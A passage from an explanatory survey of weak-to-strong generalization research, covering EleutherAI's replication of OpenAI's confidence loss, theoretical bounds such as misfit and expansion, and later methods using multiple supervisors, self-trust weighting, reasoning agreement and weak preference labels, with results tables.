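- as filters, removing the 10% of training examples where the probe disagreed most with the weak label
- as a source of new labels for the student

All three generally did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training, and results were poor on many datasets, although a probe occasionally beat the student. Other layers and settings brought no clear improvement. One likely reason is that the method suits random errors, whereas a small model tends to make the same mistake on similar questions. If most of an example's 50 neighbours carry the same wrong label, the nearest-neighbour probe will confirm the mistake.

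#### The confidence loss on small models

The confidence loss was the only change that showed signs of a consistent benefit. It beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant. EleutherAI reports p = 0.135 from a test of the average improvement and p = 0.079 from a test based on the ranks of the differences, both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

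The count of 16 looks more impressive by itself, since 16 or more wins in 21 coin tosses would come up only about 1.3% of the time. But the datasets are not fully independent, because two are versions of SciQ. The other two tests also take the size of the differences into account, so the five losses must have been large compared with most of the gains. The loss function probably helped a little on most datasets and did more harm on a few.

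This is far from the jump in median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% that OpenAI reported for its largest student. EleutherAI attributes the difference to its models being too small and too close in size. To place them on OpenAI's charts, it assumed that training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, and that the amount of text is proportional to the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of the parameter count. Llama 3 8B has 16 times as many parameters as its supervisor, which gives a factor of 256 in compute, compared with about ten million across OpenAI's models.

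EleutherAI also assumed that GPT-4 has around two trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has not published. On that assumption, GPT-4 would have used about 60,000 times as much compute as Llama 3 8B. The confidence loss makes little difference in the part of OpenAI's chart where EleutherAI's two models would fall.

The estimate is rough and probably places Llama too low. Meta trained the 8B model on far more text than is usual for its size, so it may be closer to the larger models in the paper than calculated. Even so, the replication is too weak a test of OpenAI's main claim about the confidence loss to confirm or contradict it. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 would have been a better test, since the same calculation gives it a factor of nearly 20,000 over the Qwen supervisor, but running it on all the datasets would have cost much more.

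EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks, leaving little for better methods to add. That could be true of Llama 3 8B, but it is less plausible for the largest GPT-4 models, where the confidence loss recovered considerably more than ordinary training did, without additional correct labels. EleutherAI acknowledges that its negative results may not extend to larger models.

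EleutherAI concluded, mainly from these uneven results, that overseers will need a more reliable check than ordinary human supervision. EleutherAI could tell that the confidence loss helped on 16 datasets and hurt on five only because it had the correct answers for every dataset. An overseer with only weak labels would not know whether the confidence loss would help or hurt on a new task.

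## Mathematical explanations, 2024 to 2026

Burns and colleagues had asked for a scientific understanding of their results, and theorists could work on that without large models or private data. The theorists had to explain why a student trained to imitate its supervisor doesn't copy all of the supervisor's mistakes. Between 2024 and 2026, they proposed several explanations, including limits on what the student can express, consistency between similar examples, early stopping and a good starting point from pretraining.

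### Misfit

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, May 2024) gave an explanation that several later papers extend. It treats a model as a representation followed by a final layer. The representation turns an input into a list of numbers and is fixed by pretraining. The final layer turns those numbers into a prediction, and finetuning changes only this layer. The predictions are quantities, such as how well a molecule dissolves. The distance d between two functions is the average squared difference between their predictions.

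The distance between supervisor and truth is then the supervisor's error. The distance between the trained student and its supervisor is the misfit, which measures how far the student still disagrees with the weak labels after training on them. Charikar and colleagues prove that

d(student, truth) ≤ d(supervisor, truth) − d(student, supervisor)

The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, which is the amount by which the student fails to imitate the supervisor.

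The theorem has three conditions:

- The final layers available to the student form a convex family, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the family. Linear layers meet this condition.
- The truth lies in the family, so some final layer on top of the student's representation would give exactly the right answers.
- The student finds the function in its family that fits the weak labels best across all inputs, which in practice takes plenty of data.

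The supervisor's errors can take any form.

The proof is geometric and treats every function as a point. The functions that the student can express form a convex region, which contains the truth but usually not the supervisor. Training moves the student to the point in this region closest to the supervisor, called the projection. Because the region is convex, a small step from the student straight towards the truth stays inside it, so the step cannot bring the student closer to the supervisor. The angle at the student between the directions of the supervisor and the truth must therefore be at least 90 degrees. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the opposite side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides. The opposite side here runs from the supervisor to the truth, and the errors and the misfit are squared distances, so the supervisor's error is at least the student's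 error plus the misfit.

Suppose, for example, that each input has two independent features, a and b, both with mean 0 and variance 1. The right answer is 2a, and the supervisor predicts 3a + 2b. The supervisor's error is the average of (a + 2b)², which is 1 + 4 = 5. The student's representation contains a but not b, so it can learn only multiples of a. The multiple that best fits the weak labels is 3a, which leaves a misfit of 4 to those labels and an error of 1 against the right answer. The student copies the supervisor's mistake in the coefficient of a, but not the 2b term, which it cannot represent.

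A supervisor that predicted 4a + b would also have an error of 5, but its student would learn 4a, with a misfit of 1 and an error of 4. If the supervisor's mistakes involved only a, the student would copy them all. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a gain when the student can express the supervisor's function exactly. This fits the OpenAI team's experiment with probes that could reproduce their supervisor.

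The condition that the truth lies in the family is essential. Suppose the right answer is 2a + b and the supervisor predicts 2a + 1.5b, an error of 0.25. The student learns 2a, for an error of 1. The misfit is 2.25, but the student's error is four times its supervisor's, because most of the 1.5b it dropped was correct.

Charikar and colleagues therefore prove a second version of the bound with extra error terms. If the best function the student can express has an error of ε, the bound loosens by an amount that grows with √ε. The terms for limited data shrink only with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so halving these terms takes 16 times as many labels.

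#### Testing the theorem

In simulations with 100 artificial tasks, a two-layer network supervised an eight-layer one, and the student's gain almost equalled the misfit. The gain also followed the misfit closely when models predicted molecular properties on three datasets. There, the student was MolBERT, a 12-layer language model for chemistry, and the supervisors were much smaller two-layer versions with little pretraining. The same relationship largely held when models scored school essays and French reviews of public services. It also held in simulations with non-convex families, which the theorem does not cover.

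The theorem suggests choosing the supervisor with the lowest error after subtracting the misfit. On the Lipop dataset, this rule selected the best of eight students, with an error of 1.07 against 1.24 for the worst. It also selected the best student on ESOL, but on FreeSolv it picked one with an error of about 5.0 when the best had 3.8.

The simple inequality did not hold exactly in these tests, because the student's average error was higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit for all 24 pairings of supervisor and dataset. For the student that the rule selected on ESOL, the subtraction gives −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error, and the actual error was 1.39. So the extra terms matter on real data, and the misfit is more useful for comparing students' gains than for estimating any one student's accuracy. The selection rule also requires the supervisor's true error, which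 can't be measured without the correct answers.

Another simulation showed that the larger model is not always the stronger one. When pretraining data were scarce, the two-layer network learned a better representation than the eight-layer network, which lost accuracy when it trained on the smaller network's labels.

The theorem does not closely match OpenAI's main experiments, in which the team finetuned whole networks on yes-or-no questions. A whole network can express many more functions than a final layer, and if it can copy its supervisor completely, the misfit is zero. The theorem also describes only the student that fits the weak labels best, so it cannot explain why many students were most accurate partway through training.

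### Mistakes with correct neighbours

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied classification instead, with partial funding from an OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grant. They distinguished a student's ability to correct wrong labels from what they called coverage expansion, its ability to answer well on kinds of input that the supervisor did not label.

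Their example is a crude rule for sorting film reviews. The rule labels a review positive if it uses "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and gives no label in a tie. It would mislabel "It is incredible how dull this film is" as positive. A student that only weighs individual words can reproduce the rule perfectly, including its mistakes, without learning anything more.

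A student that gives the same answer to paraphrases of a review cannot copy the rule so easily. A paraphrase of the complaint about the dull film might use the word "horrible", and the rule would label that version correctly. To copy the rule's mistake on the original, the student would have to get the paraphrase wrong too, which would raise its training loss. If enough mislabelled reviews have correctly labelled paraphrases, the student fits the labels best by getting most of the mislabelled reviews right.

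Lang and colleagues measure this with an expansion constant, c. Take any sufficiently large set of correctly labelled examples that the student could answer correctly and consistently. If the set makes up half of the correctly labelled examples, its neighbours must include more than c times half of the mislabelled ones. For a student that always agrees with itself across neighbours, the bound is

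student's error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

where α is the share of labels that are wrong, which must be below one half. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong, the student disagrees with 15% of them, and c is 0.8. The bound is then 0.15 + 0.20 × (1 − 1.2), or 11%, so the student must be better than its labels. If c is only 0.2, the bound rises to 29%, and there is no guarantee of any improvement. The full theorem adds a penalty for inconsistent answers, and a more general version requires only that the student usually agrees with itself across most neighbours.

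A similar argument covers unlabelled examples. If a review contains neither word but has labelled paraphrases, a consistent student gives the review the same answer it gives them.

They tested the theory on film reviews from IMDb. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained language model. The student's figures come from the worst of five training runs.

| True class | Rule's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error | Student's error on unlabelled reviews |
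|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 5% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 37% | 35% | 29% |

On negative reviews, the bound was below the rule's error, and the student improved on the rule. On positive reviews, the bound did not imply an improvement, and the student did slightly worse than the rule. The test covered only one dataset and one very simple supervisor, but few of the other theories have passed a test of distinguishing success from failure on real data.

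The theory predicts that the student is less likely to correct mistakes that cluster together, because a mislabelled example whose neighbours are also mislabelled has no correct labels nearby to offset it. An overseer could not run the same check, because measuring c requires knowing which labels are wrong. It also requires finding the set of examples with the worst expansion. No efficient method for this is known, so Lang and colleagues estimated it by retraining the student on many random samples.

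### The case against training directly on weak labels

*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), by Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, reaches a less favourable conclusion about direct training on weak labels than the previous two analyses, which both treat it as a reasonable method. The paper treats the problem as transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned in one setting to another. It represents a pretrained language model mathematically as a mixture of different ways of answering, each tied to a hidden concept. One component might answer as a careful expert would and another as a careless one. The aim is to get the model to use only the most desirable component.

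Weak labels contain evidence about which component people want, but also the supervisor's systematic errors. Somerstep and colleagues prove that a student fitted directly to the weak labels has a high expected squared error, and that refining the labels first can reduce it greatly. In their test on science questions, putting examples in the model's prompt taught it a style of answering without making the content worse, unlike direct finetuning.

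This is consistent with the misfit theorem. A student that is free to fit every systematic error has no misfit, so its guaranteed gain under the theorem is zero. The analyses differ mainly in how freely the student can fit the labels. In the transfer-learning account, Yao and colleagues explain, success also requires the desired way of answering to be some combination of components that the pretrained model already has.

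Somerstep and colleagues also argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student outperforms the same strong model without weak supervision. The theorems of Charikar and colleagues and Lang and colleagues compare the student only with its supervisor. Under these theorems, as under PGR, a student can count as a success even when training has made it worse.

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues prove that both direct training and label refinement are biased, meaning that some error remains however much data the student has. They also prove that a different procedure converges to the right function as it receives more samples from the strong base model and the aligned weak model. This procedure requires conditions that allow the hidden concepts to be identified from the data, and they call for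 research into methods that have such guarantees and are still practical for language models.

Wu and Sahai took another approach in *Provable weak-to-strong generalization via benign overfitting* (2024). Overfitting is benign when a model fits its training labels perfectly, including the wrong ones, and still predicts well on new examples. This can happen when a model has so many features that it can fit each wrong label with a combination of minor features that hardly affects its other answers. A mistake that follows one of the main features would do more harm, because the model would learn it as part of the general rule. According to Yao and colleagues, Wu and Sahai use random Gaussian features as an idealised stand-in for what a model learns in pretraining.

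### Which mistakes a student inherits

Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the misfit result from squared error to other losses in 2025, which matters because language models usually train with cross-entropy. Yao and colleagues point out that analyses of this kind still assume the student can come close to the true function using its pretrained representation. If it can't, the bound on the student's error becomes too loose to be informative.

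*Discrepancies are Virtue*, the 2025 paper that proposed the outperforming ratio, approaches the question through intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in a model's representation that finetuning needs for a task. Pretraining tends to reduce this number. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) summarise this and related papers as finding that the student inherits the supervisor's error in the directions both models use, and that the error shrinks elsewhere. In the numerical case above, both models used a, so the student inherited the mistake in a and lost the one in b. The theory therefore predicts little gain when the two models represent a task in the same way, even if one is much larger. It also gives some support to choosing a supervisor that differs from the student.

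*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* makes a similar distinction between errors the student can correct and errors it will replicate, based on the most prominent parts of each model's representation. It also offers measures that predict the trend in students' performance without correct labels. These could help compare supervisors, but as Li and Cai note, they rely on a particular model of how representations work.

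Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues proved in 2025 that weak-to-strong generalization can occur without pretraining, even in random-feature networks, where the hidden layer stays random and training adjusts only the layer after it. The student's larger size lets it capture patterns that its supervisor cannot represent, but training has to stop after the student has learned the consistent pattern in the labels and before it has fitted the supervisor's errors. The result predicts that the student will lose its advantage if it trains for too long. This covers a part of OpenAI's findings that the misfit theorem leaves out, since that theorem has no role for early stopping.

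### What pretraining contributes

Two papers from May 2026 analyze how a student gets from its pretrained state to the right answer during training, not just the final fit. Yao and colleagues tested saved versions of language models and showed that gains appear as pretraining progresses. They also proved a theorem about a simplified case.

In their model, the right answer depends on a single direction in a d-dimensional space. The supervisor uses a direction that is only partly aligned with the correct one. The inputs vary most along one direction, and pretraining consists of finding it. The student starts from that direction and trains on the weak labels.

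A student without pretraining starts in a random direction, which in a space of 10,000 dimensions typically has a correlation of only about 0.01 with the correct one. Such a student learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels. This is partly because Yao and colleagues chose targets with no simple linear or quadratic trend that a randomly initialised model could pick up, to represent skills that are hard to learn from scratch. Their result is therefore compatible with the one on random-feature networks.

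If pretraining brings the student close enough to the correct direction, it enters a region where training pulls it further in. After T steps, its expected squared distance from the correct direction is at most

k(2 − 2τ) + (1 − k)(7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²)

plus a term that vanishes as the number of dimensions grows. Here k starts at 1 and shrinks as training goes on, and τ is the correlation with the correct direction at the edge of the region. The size of the training steps is δ, G measures how noisy they are, and μ measures how strongly training pulls the student towards the correct direction. The supervisor's bias, φ, is the most by which its labels can distort that pull. The bound therefore moves from a value set by the starting point to a floor set by the training noise and the supervisor's bias, and more training on the same kind of labels cannot lower that floor.

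The theorem predicts that students will fail to beat their supervisors unless pretraining aligns them well enough with the task and the supervisor's bias is small compared with the pull towards the truth. As predicted, students in simulations beat their supervisors only when alignment exceeded a threshold. The guaranteed region is very narrow, between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees around the correct direction for the three networks for which Yao and colleagues calculated it, but in simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees.

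The bound can show an improvement only over supervisors outside this region. Inside it, a supervisor's squared distance from the truth is at most φ²/μ², while the student's bound never falls below twice that. The bound also levels off, so it does not reproduce the later decline towards the supervisor's accuracy seen in the simulations.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, allow the student's internal features to change during training. Their student is a two-layer network that learns a reward made up of several tasks. Pretraining has narrowed each task's feature to an s-dimensional subspace of the full d dimensions, but has not determined its exact direction. The supervisor is a small network that specialises in one task and has already learned nearly the right direction for it. The student generates inputs related to that task, the supervisor scores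 them, and the student trains on a transformed version of the scores.

Awano and Suzuki prove that the number of examples the student needs to find the direction grows roughly with s^1.5 and does not depend on d. This makes the idea of elicitation precise, since the pretrained knowledge narrows the search and the weak labels complete it. They also suggest that generative finetuning may have helped OpenAI's reward models by concentrating the inputs that a model generates on the relevant task, which their theorem requires.

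The student also keeps its features for other tasks, provided that those tasks have enough neurons or little weight in the reward. In a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128, most of the features for the other task hardly moved in 10,000 steps. With standard finetuning on correct labels, neurons for the other task drifted towards the target direction, reaching an alignment of about 0.8, and lost their original feature. However, the two students differed in their inputs as well as their labels. The weakly supervised student generated inputs focused on the right task, while the other learned from inputs spread over the whole space.

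"Generalization" has a narrower meaning here than in OpenAI's experiments. The theorem assumes that the supervisor's errors are small, and those errors limit the accuracy it guarantees on the target task. The student surpasses its supervisor because it also retains skills that the supervisor never had. The theorem explains how a weak model can bring out a feature without damaging others, but not how a student corrects its supervisor's mistakes. It also covers only the network's first layer, so it is unknown whether the finished reward model would still score the other tasks well.

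### Detecting a gain without the answers

An overseer of a superhuman model could measure the misfit, compare supervisors with each other and test whether the student's answers are consistent. But without ground truth, they could not confirm that the conditions for any of these theorems' guarantees hold. In November 2026, Li and Cai proved that in an important class of cases no method can give a guarantee that is checkable without ground truth, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

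Their result covers squared error and students that are linear in their labels, so that training on the average of two sets of labels gives the average of the two students. Final layers trained on a fixed representation are usually of this kind. In their example, u, z and v are independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and the student can use u and z but not v. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z. The truth could be either of two opposite functions:

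| Truth | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | 1 | −1 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | 1 | 3 |

Two cases can have the same inputs, weak labels, student and misfit, yet training on the weak labels helps in one and hurts in the other. An overseer without correct labels cannot tell which case applies, so any test they use to detect a gain must have an error rate of at least 50% in one of the two cases.

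The misfit theorem does not apply here because the truth depends on v, which the student cannot use. If the overseer knew that the student could represent the truth, the misfit would give the exact gain for a linear family, but unlabelled data cannot confirm this. Li and Cai also show that knowing exactly how the supervisors learned from the truth would narrow the uncertainty, as would certain assumptions about how different supervisors' errors are related. Unlabelled data cannot confirm these assumptions either.

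An overseer can use a modest number of correct labels to judge whether training on a set of weak labels would help. In simulations, Li and Cai counted how many correct labels were needed to make this judgment for several sets with at most a 10% chance of any mistake. About 100 to 110 were enough for either two or 256 judgments when they all depended on the same missing information. When each depended on different information, the number rose from 175 for two judgments to 749 for 256. Halving the gain from training roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. All of these experiments used artificial data, and the theory does not cover full finetuning of a language model.

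Even where people could supply a few hundred correct labels, the labels would provide little information about rare failures. If one kind of back door appears in one in 10,000 programs, a random sample of 1,000 correctly labelled programs will contain no example of it about 90% of the time.

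## New methods and new tasks built on the setup, 2024 to 2025

Some researchers kept the original experiment's basic design but changed one part of it. They used several supervisors instead of one, tried other loss functions, had the models write out solutions or chat replies, or looked at properties other than accuracy. Most reported improvements over naive finetuning. The improvements are hard to compare because the studies used different models and tasks, and some methods used information that people supervising a superhuman model would not have.

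### More than one supervisor

Human expertise is spread over many specialists. Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, tested whether a group of narrow supervisors could teach a student better than one generalist. They built on OpenAI's image experiment, with AlexNet as the supervisor and DINOv2, a newer vision model, as the student. They divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet among two, four and then eight specialists, so that each of the eight knew only 125 classes. The training works like this:

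1. The student learns from a generalist that covers all the classes.
2. For each image, the method compares the specialists' answers with the student's current prediction and picks the specialist whose answer is closest.
3. It discards labels on which teacher and student disagree too much, judging by their top three classes.
4. The student trains on the remaining labels, and the process repeats with narrower specialists.

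When Liu and Alahi used the correct answers to pick the right specialist for every image, label accuracy rose by more than five percentage points each time they doubled the number of specialists. When the student chose the specialists itself, the increase was about two-thirds as large. With eight specialists and the filter, PGR was more than 15% higher than with the generalist alone. On DomainNet, a collection of sketches, paintings, photographs and other kinds of picture, six specialists raised PGR by 14% to 17%.

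Some of this comes from how the researchers created the specialists. Knowing which specialist to ask narrows the answer from 1,000 classes to 125, and every image belonged to a class that some specialist covered. An overseer could know which experts cover which subjects, but no specialist would be the right choice for a question outside all their fields.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* proposes RAVEN, a method that does not need specialist supervisors. The supervisors can be identical except for their random seeds. The student trains on a weighted average of their labels, and RAVEN adjusts the weights along with the student's final layer. This could reduce the loss simply by giving more weight to whichever supervisor already agrees with the student, so RAVEN starts with equal weights and only the examples on which all the supervisors agree. By the end of training,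 the most accurate supervisor usually had the largest weight, although the student was not trained on any ground-truth labels.

RAVEN's main test was on unfamiliar data, such as wildlife photographs from new camera locations and medical images from new hospitals. Across three such datasets, the supervisor averaged 45.6% accuracy and the naive student 46.8%. A plain average of three supervisors' labels raised the student to 49.7%, and RAVEN raised it to 52.0%. The ceiling was about 84%, so even the RAVEN student recovered only a small part of the gap.

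A single supervisor can also give several answers to the same question. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* describes asking the supervisor each question in different wordings, then removing labels or giving them less weight where its answers vary. The method needs no correct labels, so a human overseer could use it too. But it cannot catch a mistake that the supervisor repeats under every wording.

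### When to trust the student

OpenAI's confidence loss gives the student's own answers a fixed weight, α, once training is under way. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, replaced α with a weight that changes from image to image:

β = exp(CE(f, f̂)) / [exp(CE(f, f̂)) + exp(CE(f, f̂_w))]

Here f is the student's prediction, f̂ is its top answer and f̂_w is the supervisor's top answer. Guo and colleagues wanted the student to rely more on its own answer when it was confident.

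The printed formula does the opposite. The cross-entropy between a prediction and a single answer is the negative log of the probability assigned to that answer, so the formula simplifies to β = p_w / (p_s + p_w), where p_s is the probability the student assigns to its own top answer and p_w is the probability it assigns to the supervisor's. When the two models agree, β is 50%. When the student assigns 90% to its own answer and 5% to the supervisor's, β is only about 5%, and the weak label gets almost all the weight. Guo and colleagues' released code may differ from the formula.

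In the paper's experiments, the adaptive loss beat the fixed one in all seven comparisons where the student had only weak labels, but by just 0.13 to 0.42 percentage points. In one of these, a ResNet50 with 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet supervised a larger pretrained model. The student reached 82.3% with ordinary distillation, 82.4% with the fixed confidence loss and 82.5% with the adaptive one, while the ceiling was 83.5%. The paper also reports students that outperformed the same models trained on correct labels, but those students had the correct labels as well as the weak ones. Correct labels wouldn't be available if the aim were to supervise a model on questions nobody can answer. None of the students trained on weak labels alone reached the ceiling.

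Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a student should use the weak label on questions it can already answer. They trained the student to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They used ARC, a set of science questions with an answer key, and counted a question as known if the student answered it correctly.

The student was then trained on a different dataset, which had no ground-truth labels. For questions where P(IK) was above 80%, the training target was the student's own answer. For the rest, it was the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 supervising Qwen-14B on SciQ, this gave 83.3% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for naive finetuning, 82.2% for OpenAI's confidence loss and 93.4% for the ceiling.

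The comparison favours the new method because only its student had learned from ARC's correct answers. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, Lang, Huang and Li also trained the student to predict P(IK) on ARC without using the predictions to choose labels. On SciQ, this training alone raised PGR from 45% to 64%, and the full method reached 71%, so most of the gain came from the extra training. On CosmosQA, a reading test, the corresponding figures were 21%, 30% and 45%, so choosing and adjusting the labels accounted for most of the gain.

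Like the label filter of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the predictor was less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of question. After training on ARC, it separated questions the student could answer from those it could not with an AUC of 0.89 on SciQ, another science dataset, but only 0.48, no better than guessing, on the school maths problems of GSM8K. Training the predictor on GSM8K itself raised the AUC there to 0.69, so the student contained some information about which maths problems it could solve, but the predictor trained on science questions did not detect it.

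### Written reasoning

OpenAI's confidence loss assumes a fixed set of possible answers, so it does not extend naturally to a model that writes out its solutions. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* reports that naive finetuning can work badly for such models. A Gemma-2b supervisor solved 25.2% of GSM8K's test problems. Llama2-70b, trained on all of Gemma's solutions to a separate set of problems, solved 29.0%, far below its ceiling of about 72%. On the harder competition problems in the MATH dataset, the student solved 10.0%, less than its supervisor's 11.6%.

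The paper's alternative relies on agreement between the two models:

1. The student reads four of the supervisor's solutions as examples, then solves the training problems itself.
2. The researchers keep only the problems on which both models reach the same final answer, and finetune the student on those solutions. They can do this again with the improved student.
3. The student solves each problem ten times. If at least six attempts give the same answer, the researchers treat it as correct and train the student to prefer solutions that reach it over solutions that don't. One solution in each pair comes from the supervisor.

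Two models are less likely to arrive at the same wrong number than to make the same mistake on a yes-or-no question. With Gemma as the supervisor, 88% of the answers that survived the second step were correct, but GPT-4o found the reasoning free of errors in only about 73% of the solutions. After the third step, the student solved 64.5% of the test problems.

The student contributed most of this improvement. Without any examples, it solved at most 18.4% of the problems. Given Gemma's four examples and no finetuning, it solved 56.5%, and a more carefully chosen set of four raised this to 64.1%. The weak solutions helped, but perhaps more by showing the student how to set out an answer than by providing thousands of labels to copy.

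With the newer Llama3-70b, prompting brought out most of the model's ability on GSM8K and MATH, and finetuning added little or lowered performance. The researchers therefore moved to OlympicArena, a much harder set of problems, with Llama3-8b-instruct as the supervisor. The supervisor answered 37 of 313 test questions correctly, the naive student 39, and the student trained with the full method 49. The ten-question lead over the naive student is encouraging but not conclusive, since each count has a standard error of about six.

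*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) takes long solutions from small models that were trained to reason and uses them to finetune a more capable student that was not. It compares versions of the method that differ in whether the teacher's final answers were correct. Unlike checking whether two models agree, selecting solutions by correctness requires an answer key, which people would not have for problems they cannot solve.

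### Preferences between replies

Reward modelling had given the worst results in 2023. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, reached a much more hopeful conclusion by evaluating finished assistants instead of reward models. They used about 100,000 public comparisons from Anthropic, in which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful and harmless of two replies. OPT-125M, a very small model, learned from half of these and labelled the rest.

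The students, mostly with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, learned from these labels through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO minimises the same loss as a reward model, but defines the score of a reply y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where π is the probability that the model writes the reply, π_ref is the same probability before this stage of training, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. To give a reply a higher score, the model has to become more likely to write it. Tao and Li trained a second set of students on the crowd workers' own choices for the same pairs of replies.

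A separate reward model then graded the students' responses. OPT-13B scored 6.91 after training on weak labels and 6.69 after training on human labels, while Mistral-7B scored 7.90 and 7.19, respectively. GPT-4 compared the weak-label and human-label students on 100 prompts and rated them about even. Yet the weak labels, which came from OPT-125M, had matched the crowd workers' labels on only 60.6% of the pairs.

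The students did well because many of the disagreements between OPT-125M and the crowd workers were over replies of similar quality, where a wrong label did little damage. In 44.3% of all the disagreements, the grading model agreed with OPT-125M rather than the crowd worker. Tao and Li also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter student only on pairs where OPT-125M had disagreed with the human, and it still scored 4.01. When they instead reversed the human choices on randomly selected pairs and trained only on those, the score fell to 1.53.

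Tao and Li say their findings challenge those of Burns and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. The 2023 experiment used human choices as the answer key and tested how well a student predicted them. Tao and Li compared human labels with weak labels and had another model judge the resulting replies. A student could predict crowd workers' choices poorly and still write replies that a reward model scores highly.

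Their test also barely distinguished good supervisors from bad ones. For the 1.3-billion-parameter student, labels from OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B gave scores of 4.84, 4.78 and 4.91, while human labels gave 4.63 and GPT-4's gave 4.52. Since GPT-4's labels produced a slightly worse assistant than a 125-million-parameter model's, the test probably cannot show much about how good a supervisor needs to be. Across five random splits of the data, the average advantage over human labels was only 0.14, well within the variation between runs. The results support the claim that a small model can replace crowd workers on ordinary requests, but they don't show what happens when people cannot judge the replies.

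*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* also used DPO, on the harmlessness part of the same data, and reports a less favourable result. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one, and GPT-4o judged the replies. The supervisor's win rate was 59.8%, the naive student's 61.5% and the ceiling 67.0%, for a PGR of 23%. Using three supervisors and RAVEN raised the student's win rate to 63.6% and the PGR to 53%. Weak preference labels therefore do not always work as well as human ones, even on everyday conversations.

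### Fairness, robustness and privacy

Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, asked whether a student also improves on its supervisor in ways that accuracy does not measure. They used Pythia language models, with 14 million parameters for the supervisor and 410 million for the student, and tested four properties:

- fairness: whether the model predicts a high income equally often for men and women in US census data
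- robustness to changes of style, such as a film review rewritten in Shakespearean English
- robustness to text that someone has altered to mislead the model
- privacy: how much of the Enron emails in its training data the model reproduces when given the beginning of one

With no special training, students were more robust than their supervisors in both ways, but no fairer. Pawelczyk and colleagues then trained only the supervisor for each property, for example by penalising any correlation between sex and predicted income. The students became fairer, but not fairer than the supervisor. They surpassed the supervisor only in robustness to style, with 75% accuracy compared with 72%. When both models received the special training, the student was better than the supervisor on every property except privacy.

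That last result does not show how much the supervisor contributed, because the study did not include a student that received the special training but learned from an ordinary supervisor's labels. Such a student might have become just as fair.

The student was always worse at privacy than its supervisor. Without privacy training, the supervisor reproduced 18% of the email text and the student 45%. When both had privacy training, the supervisor reproduced 14% and the student 26%. Larger models memorise more, and the student trained on different emails from those its supervisor had learned to protect. The supervisor's labels cannot pass on privacy, because it depends on how the student stores its own training data.

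### Whether the gains add up

The table below lists one result from each of four studies to show how different their starting points were. Accuracies are in percent. The GSM8K ceiling and some of the PGRs are calculated from figures in the papers.

| Study and task | Supervisor and student | Supervisor | Naive student | New method | Ceiling | PGR, naive | PGR, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
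| Guo and colleagues, ImageNet | ResNet50, ViT-B | 80.4 | 82.3 | 82.5 | 83.5 | 62% | 68% |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, ImageNet | seven AlexNets, DINO ViT-B/8 | 54.9 | 66.8 | 68.4 | 74.5 | 61% | 69% |
| Lang, Huang and Li, SciQ | GPT-2, Qwen-14B | 64.7 | 77.9 | 83.3 | 93.4 | 46% | 65% |
| *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, GSM8K | Gemma-2b, Llama2-70b | 25.2 | 29.0 | 64.5 | 72.0 | 8% | 84% |

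The first two rows have almost the same PGRs, but the student beat its supervisor by about 2 points in one and 13 in the other. The improvement on GSM8K looks the most impressive, partly because naive finetuning did so badly there. Studies that ran several methods with the same models and data give the best evidence about which method is better.

Two of the studies did this for the confidence losses. The next table gives the student's accuracy in nine such tests, excluding those where the supervisor labelled unfamiliar data. The ImageNet and Amazon results come from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, and the others from Lang, Huang and Li.

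| Task | Supervisor and student | Naive | Fixed confidence loss | Adaptive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AlexNet, DINO ViT-B/8 | 66.8 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| Amazon reviews | Llama 1B, Llama 8B | 70.2 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Amazon reviews | Qwen 0.5B, Qwen 7B | 68.6 | 68.2 | 68.1 |
| SciQ | GPT-2, Qwen-14B | 77.9 | 82.2 | 74.0 |
| BoolQ | GPT-2, Qwen-14B | 65.9 | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2, Qwen-14B | 72.0 | 73.4 | 67.8 |
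| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B, Qwen-14B | 88.1 | 89.5 | 89.6 |
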